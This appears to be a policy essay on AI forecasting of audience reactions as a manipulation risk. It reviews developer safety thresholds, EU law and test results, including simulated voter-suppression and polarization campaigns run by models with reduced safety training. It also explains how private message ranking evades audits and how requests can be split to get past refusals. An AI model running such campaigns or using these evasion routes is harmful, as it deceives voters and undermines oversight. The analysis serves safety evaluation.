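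Opponents can use the same forecasters. If each side gains 2 points by selecting messages better, neither has an advantage. The public may still be worse off, because both sides have stopped choosing messages for their accuracy.

### Private testing and cheap testing

The sceptic's point about live tests is weaker for senders who can't run them. A live test shows the message to real people, any of whom can save a copy or complain. With a forecaster, a sender can reject many drafts without showing them to anyone. This secrecy is hardly new for ordinary campaigns, which keep most of their test results private anyway. It matters more to a foreign operation that would risk exposure by recruiting test subjects, or to someone whose drafts are too false or inflammatory to show to strangers.

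Hewitt and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many more votes a campaign would win by spending the best possible share of its media budget on testing ads. A campaign with $1 million would gain 1,581 votes on top of about 5,000, a 32% increase. One with $5 million would gain 15,197 on top of about 25,000, a 61% increase. They conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections, because only rich campaigns can afford to run large tests and then show the winning ad to many people.

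A cheap forecaster would give everyone else part of that advantage. In their data, s was about half the average effect, so choosing the message with the highest forecast out of 100 multiplies the average effect by about 1 + 2.5 × r × 0.51. A free forecaster would match the $1 million campaign's gain from testing with an r of about 0.25, and the $5 million campaign's with an r of about 0.48. This assumes that the effects of 100 AI-written messages would vary as much as those of professional ads, though they may vary less. But the required accuracy is low enough that small groups could benefit long before forecasts are as accurate as a good experiment. They would still have to pay for an audience, or attract one with posts whose spread is hard to predict.

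### Forecasts that move opinion

A synthetic poll may also influence people directly if somebody publishes it. Suppose true support for a candidate is p, a published poll puts it at F, and people move a fraction k of the way toward the published figure. Support then becomes

p + k(F − p)

If true support is 47%, the synthetic poll shows 54% and k is 0.1, support rises to 47.7%, and the poll's error appears to be 6.3 points instead of 7. If k is negative, perhaps because the candidate's supporters grow complacent, support falls instead. Nobody seems to have measured k for synthetic polls.

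The effect could be larger where a poll triggers a decision. Suppose a debate's organizers invite every candidate who polls above 10%, and a synthetic poll puts a little-known candidate at 12% when real support is 6%. The candidate gets an invitation, and the publicity might raise real support to 12%. A poll showing 6% would also have looked correct, because without the invitation support would have stayed at 6%. Comparing each poll with later support would not reveal which one was wrong when it came out.

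Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor whom Karpas also interviewed, worries about a slower version of this. If political leaders ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public, she argues, people's shared picture of reality will be artificial at its core. This had already partly happened when chatbots' answers about the midterms gave voters figures from Wedgewood's invented polls, which had no real respondents.

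### Early warning and better corrections

Defenders can use the same forecasts, and their task is easier in one respect. A manipulator choosing between drafts needs a forecast before publication, when predictions of spread are poor, while a platform or fact-checking group can wait for the first reactions. In the Reddit meme study, even half an hour of reactions greatly improved the forecast. Most alarms about rare events would still be false, but a fact-checker would lose only the time it takes to look at each post.

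Election observers don't yet seem to work this way. The National Democratic Institute's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (2026) is a guide for citizen groups that monitor deepfakes, fake accounts and other AI-generated content in elections. It doesn't cover how these groups could use generative AI themselves.

The selection formula also applies to corrections. A health agency could have a model write 100 replies to a rumor about a vaccine and publish the one with the best forecast. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But outside a study, the agency would have the same trouble reaching people as a manipulator, since those who believe the rumor may not want to discuss it.

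Covert persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in its answers, so outside auditors could catch it by regularly asking the same questions and looking for a political shift. These audits would not detect a sender who uses a forecaster to choose what to publish, because the forecaster ranks the options before anything appears in public. A company that runs the forecaster on its servers may be able to see the requests, but only the sender can see them if the forecaster runs on the sender's own computer.

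## Manipulation thresholds in safety frameworks and law

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. These frameworks usually cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some frameworks and European law now cover manipulation too, but mostly by models that persuade people directly or run influence campaigns. No developer appears to have set a limit on how well a model can forecast attention or opinion, or to have published a test of that ability.

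### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold consists of a named harm, a test, a level of ability that triggers action, and the safeguards required at that level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels and includes one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

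The company assesses each new frontier model against the critical level before its first public release. It also sets a lower alert threshold to warn staff when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it scored 80 on some test, and models typically gain 10 points between assessments. The company might set the alert at 65. If a model scores 68, staff have to work out how close it is to the critical level and plan a response.

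If a model reaches the critical level, the company can release it only after an internal body accepts a safety case, which is an argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. The safeguards may include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The company can also consider what is already available, because another release adds less risk if a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

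A review of the April 2026 version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement but criticizes its continued reliance on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. That is a bigger problem for manipulation than for weapons because experts agree much less about what would count as severe harm from manipulation.

### What the developers' frameworks cover

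Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and severe harm would reasonably be expected to result. Only harm beyond what would happen without generative AI counts.

Google DeepMind kept this level in its April 2026 revision but still calls it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The revision also introduced "tracked" levels for significant risks below the critical level, but none for manipulation. The company advises against very costly protection for the weights of a model that reaches this level, because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

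OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. The beta version of its framework had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and either would be hard to trace to a set of messages.

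OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures apply however persuasive a model is, so no test result triggers stronger ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for also dropping its requirement for safety tests of fine-tuned models. That change matters for forecasting because fine-tuning produced the best forecaster in the headline tests.

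Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for persuasion or manipulation. Anthropic covers manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements.

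When Anthropic announced the compliance framework in December 2025, its summary of the risks covered did not mention manipulation, but a summary updated in July 2026 did. The announcement was about California's SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes and loss of control. European rules do name manipulation, so they are probably the main reason for Anthropic's threshold.

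Anthropic's threshold has two tiers. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it has to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It also has to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

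Some developers outside the United States and Britain also treat persuasion as a frontier risk. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of risk. It places most of the models tested in the yellow zone for this risk, which calls for stronger safeguards but not a halt.

### European rules

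The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and one way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The code names four risks that every signatory has to assess. The AI evaluation organization METR (2025) lists them in a template based mainly on the code: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed the code, so it has to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

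The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But the code lets developers choose their own manipulation thresholds, and those of Google DeepMind and Anthropic are quite different. A model could be good at running thousands of fake accounts without being unusually persuasive in conversation, or the reverse.

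An appendix to the code lists forecasting, along with long-term planning, among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk. It doesn't mention forecasting public opinion or set a threshold for it. A provider could reasonably assess audience forecasting under this heading, but could also cover the heading with a test of how well the model plans a software project.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Because the ban covers conduct, it applies regardless of how capable the model is. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising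 is not in itself harmful manipulation.

Article 5 does not prevent a mayor's campaign from asking a model which of ten truthful advertisements would win the most votes. If one of the advertisements instead falsely stated that polling stations had closed, showing it to voters might break Article 5's ban as well as ordinary election law. It is less clear that a system that only ranked the advertisements would have used a deceptive technique, because the deception is in the advertisement.

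The Act's list of high-risk uses comes closer to this case because it includes AI systems intended to influence how people vote. But it excludes systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools for organizing or optimizing a campaign's administration and logistics. If a forecasting model ranks drafts for campaign staff, voters don't see the rankings, so the campaign could argue that the exclusion applies. A regulator could reply that choosing the most persuasive message is neither administration nor logistics.

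### What recent tests measured

The most detailed recent results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. Testers put the model in a simulated set of social media platforms, where it could create or acquire accounts, publish posts and track how they performed. They told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The simulation banned some accounts and limited the model's posting rate to test whether it could adapt.

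In one scenario, the model had to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to find divisions between demographic groups and inflame them with emotional messages. Testers ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. They used versions of the models with reduced safety training, since the fully trained versions refused the task. The table shows the median scores, out of 32, at the hardest level.

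| Model | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classed the result as inconclusive. The model's score was close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate levels of ability near the threshold. The test also used Claude to simulate the targets, and their reactions can't show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

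Using Claude as the audience would be an even bigger problem in a forecasting test, because a Claude model that predicts how Claude-simulated users will react is partly predicting its own behavior. In the simulated debates described earlier, the outcome depended heavily on which company's model played the participants, so success with one simulated public is weak evidence of success with a real one.

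The campaign test involves some forecasting, since a model that chooses good messages should do better. But the model can also see how its posts perform and adjust, and the score covers the whole campaign. A high score could therefore come from good account management, quick adjustment or accurate forecasts. Anthropic's November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also covered influence campaigns.

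Google DeepMind tests AI manipulation in experiments with people, using a design it published in March (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a condition without AI or to one of two conditions with a model, which differ in whether its steering is explicit. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act on them, and explain the study. The company distinguishes efficacy, which is how well the model changes people's beliefs and behavior, from propensity, which is how readily it uses manipulative methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation, among other risks.

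This design measures real treatment effects, which Anthropic's simulation can't, but it doesn't test forecasting because nobody asks the model beforehand which condition will change people's attitudes most.

Other tests measure only whether a model will help. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 600 election-related requests, half of which broke the company's rules. The model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the requests that broke the rules and refused none of the others. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately 90% of the time.

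The research organization FAR.AI tests how often models try to persuade people of harmful ideas. In August 2025, even the most cautious model it tested tried to in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. In its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the rate was near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 but had risen for Google's Gemini.

Refusals offer little protection against the misuse of forecasts. A request to write a false message about polling stations is easy to recognize, but a request to predict which of two headlines will get more clicks looks the same whether it comes from a newspaper or a propagandist. The propagandist can write the false version separately.

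### What the thresholds would miss

A sender could have one model write 100 messages, use a second to rank them, and post the winner by hand. Google DeepMind's level, as worded, doesn't cover the ranking, however accurate it is, because the audience never interacts with the second model. The ranking also falls well short of Anthropic's Tier 2, because a person runs the campaign, and it is only one of the steps that count toward Tier 1. The European code is broad enough to include the ranking model, since it could help someone target a large population, but the developer would have to decide to test for this.

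Some developers test general forecasting ability. Google DeepMind and xAI, for example, have systems near the top of ForecastBench, but its overall scores don't show how well a model can predict which appeal will move an audience. The companies also treat forecasting on this benchmark as a useful skill and attach no safeguards to a high score.

### The case for a forecasting threshold

The main argument for a threshold is that forecasting makes other abilities more effective, as the reward model did in the British persuasion experiments. A developer would miss this gain if it tested only how persuasive its model's first reply is.

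Forecasting is also easier to measure than manipulation. To test whether a model can manipulate people, researchers have to expose volunteers to it or use simulated ones. To test forecasting, they can compare the model's predictions with the results of experiments that publishers, charities or campaigns have already run. The model doesn't talk to anyone, and the results come from real people, so the test avoids the simulated targets that made Anthropic's result inconclusive.

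Misuse of forecasts may leave little trace, because the ranking happens before anything appears in public. If accurate forecasting became dangerous, developers would be more likely to notice before release than through later reports of misuse.

### The case against

The most serious practical objection is that most uses of these forecasts are harmless or beneficial. Very few people have a legitimate need for help making a biological weapon, so a developer can block most such requests without turning away many legitimate users. But newspapers, shops, charities and health agencies all have good reasons to ask which message will work, and any safeguard strict enough to stop a propagandist from asking the same question would also stop many of these users.

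The proven uplift is also small. Even an excellent forecaster would have added less than a point to an advertisement's effect in the 2020 presidential race, and nobody has shown that GoLaxy had an accurate forecaster.

There is no agreement on how much manipulation would be severe, either. A threshold for weapons can refer to deaths, but a shift in opinion of a tenth of a point could decide one election and make no difference in another, and the forecaster's developer can't know which election a customer has in mind. The developer could easily set a threshold for accuracy, such as a correlation of 0.6, but would also have to explain why 0.6 is dangerous and 0.5 isn't.

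By OpenAI's criteria, the risk from forecasting is plausible and unusually measurable, but no one has shown that it is severe. It is only partly new, since advertisers have tested messages for decades. The harm is rarely instantaneous. People can often correct a false belief, but they can't rerun an election, so someone who gives most weight to elections could reasonably disagree with OpenAI's conclusion.

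A threshold for large developers might also cover the wrong companies. In the headline tests, records of readers' past behavior mattered more than the model's power. Platforms, publishers and advertising companies hold most such records. Safeguards on the largest language models would do little to stop someone who had the records and a small open model.

These objections are stronger against restricting forecasts than against measuring how well models make them. A developer could publish a score without limiting anyone's access, and existing frameworks could include one. OpenAI has "research categories" for risks that it studies but doesn't yet track, and Google DeepMind has said it may add tracked levels for further risks. A few years of scores would show whether forecasting ability is growing fast enough to justify a threshold.

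### What a sound test would need

The outcomes should come from after the model's training data ends. That leaves little time before release, because Mythos 5.1's knowledge ends in June 2026 and Anthropic released it on September 1. About two months of headline tests and posts might be enough to measure forecasts of attention. Elections and yearly polls would take longer, so the developer could record the model's forecasts of them at release and publish the scores later.

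Unpublished experiments would give an answer sooner. A company that tests advertisements could give the messages to an independent evaluator, who would collect the model's forecasts before looking at the results. Even older experiments would be safe from direct leakage if their results never appeared online. The evaluator would still need to check whether the company had shown the winning message far more widely than the rest, which could make the winner obvious.

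The test should have separate scores for clicks, changes of opinion and actions such as signing a petition, since a model can be good at one and poor at another. It should also compare many versions of a message on the same issue, because a model can score well across issues and still rank the messages within each issue poorly.

Evaluators should compare each score with that of a simple baseline. For an opinion shift, the baseline is a forecast of no change, or a running average or trend where there are enough polls. For a set of messages, it is a forecast that they will all work equally well. Evaluators should also compare the new model with the alternatives a sender could use without it, such as a classifier trained on earlier advertisements, experienced campaign staff and a small live test.

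Suppose that, for messages on one issue, an existing tool's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects and the new model's have a correlation of 0.5. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, a sender who picks the message with the best forecast out of 100 would gain about half a point more with the new model than with the existing tool. A live test would need about 250 people per message to match the existing tool and about 830 to match the new model. At $2.50 a person, matching the new model would cost roughly $145,000 more for 100 messages. A regulator could debate whether that is too large an advantage, which would be harder with only the correlations.

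The evaluator also has to correct for noise in the experiments. If 800 people saw each message, the correlation between the measured effects and the true ones would be only about 0.49. Even a perfect forecaster would then show a correlation of about 0.49, and the model in the example would show one of about 0.25. Dividing the model's observed correlation by 0.49 gives an estimate of its real accuracy. Without this correction, a developer could pass a dangerous model by testing it on small experiments.

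Testing only prompted models would also understate what a determined user could do. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. The evaluator should therefore test a version without safety training and then fine-tune the model on as much audience data as a campaign or foreign agency could plausibly obtain. The test messages should be newer than the training data, and some should come from publishers or countries it didn't cover.

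A small open model should receive the same fine-tuning. If it does as well as the large model, the large model adds little to what a manipulator could already do, however well it scores, and restricting it would mainly inconvenience legitimate users. If the large model does much better, especially on issues with few past experiments, its developer would have a reason to restrict fine-tuning on audience records or to check who requests it.
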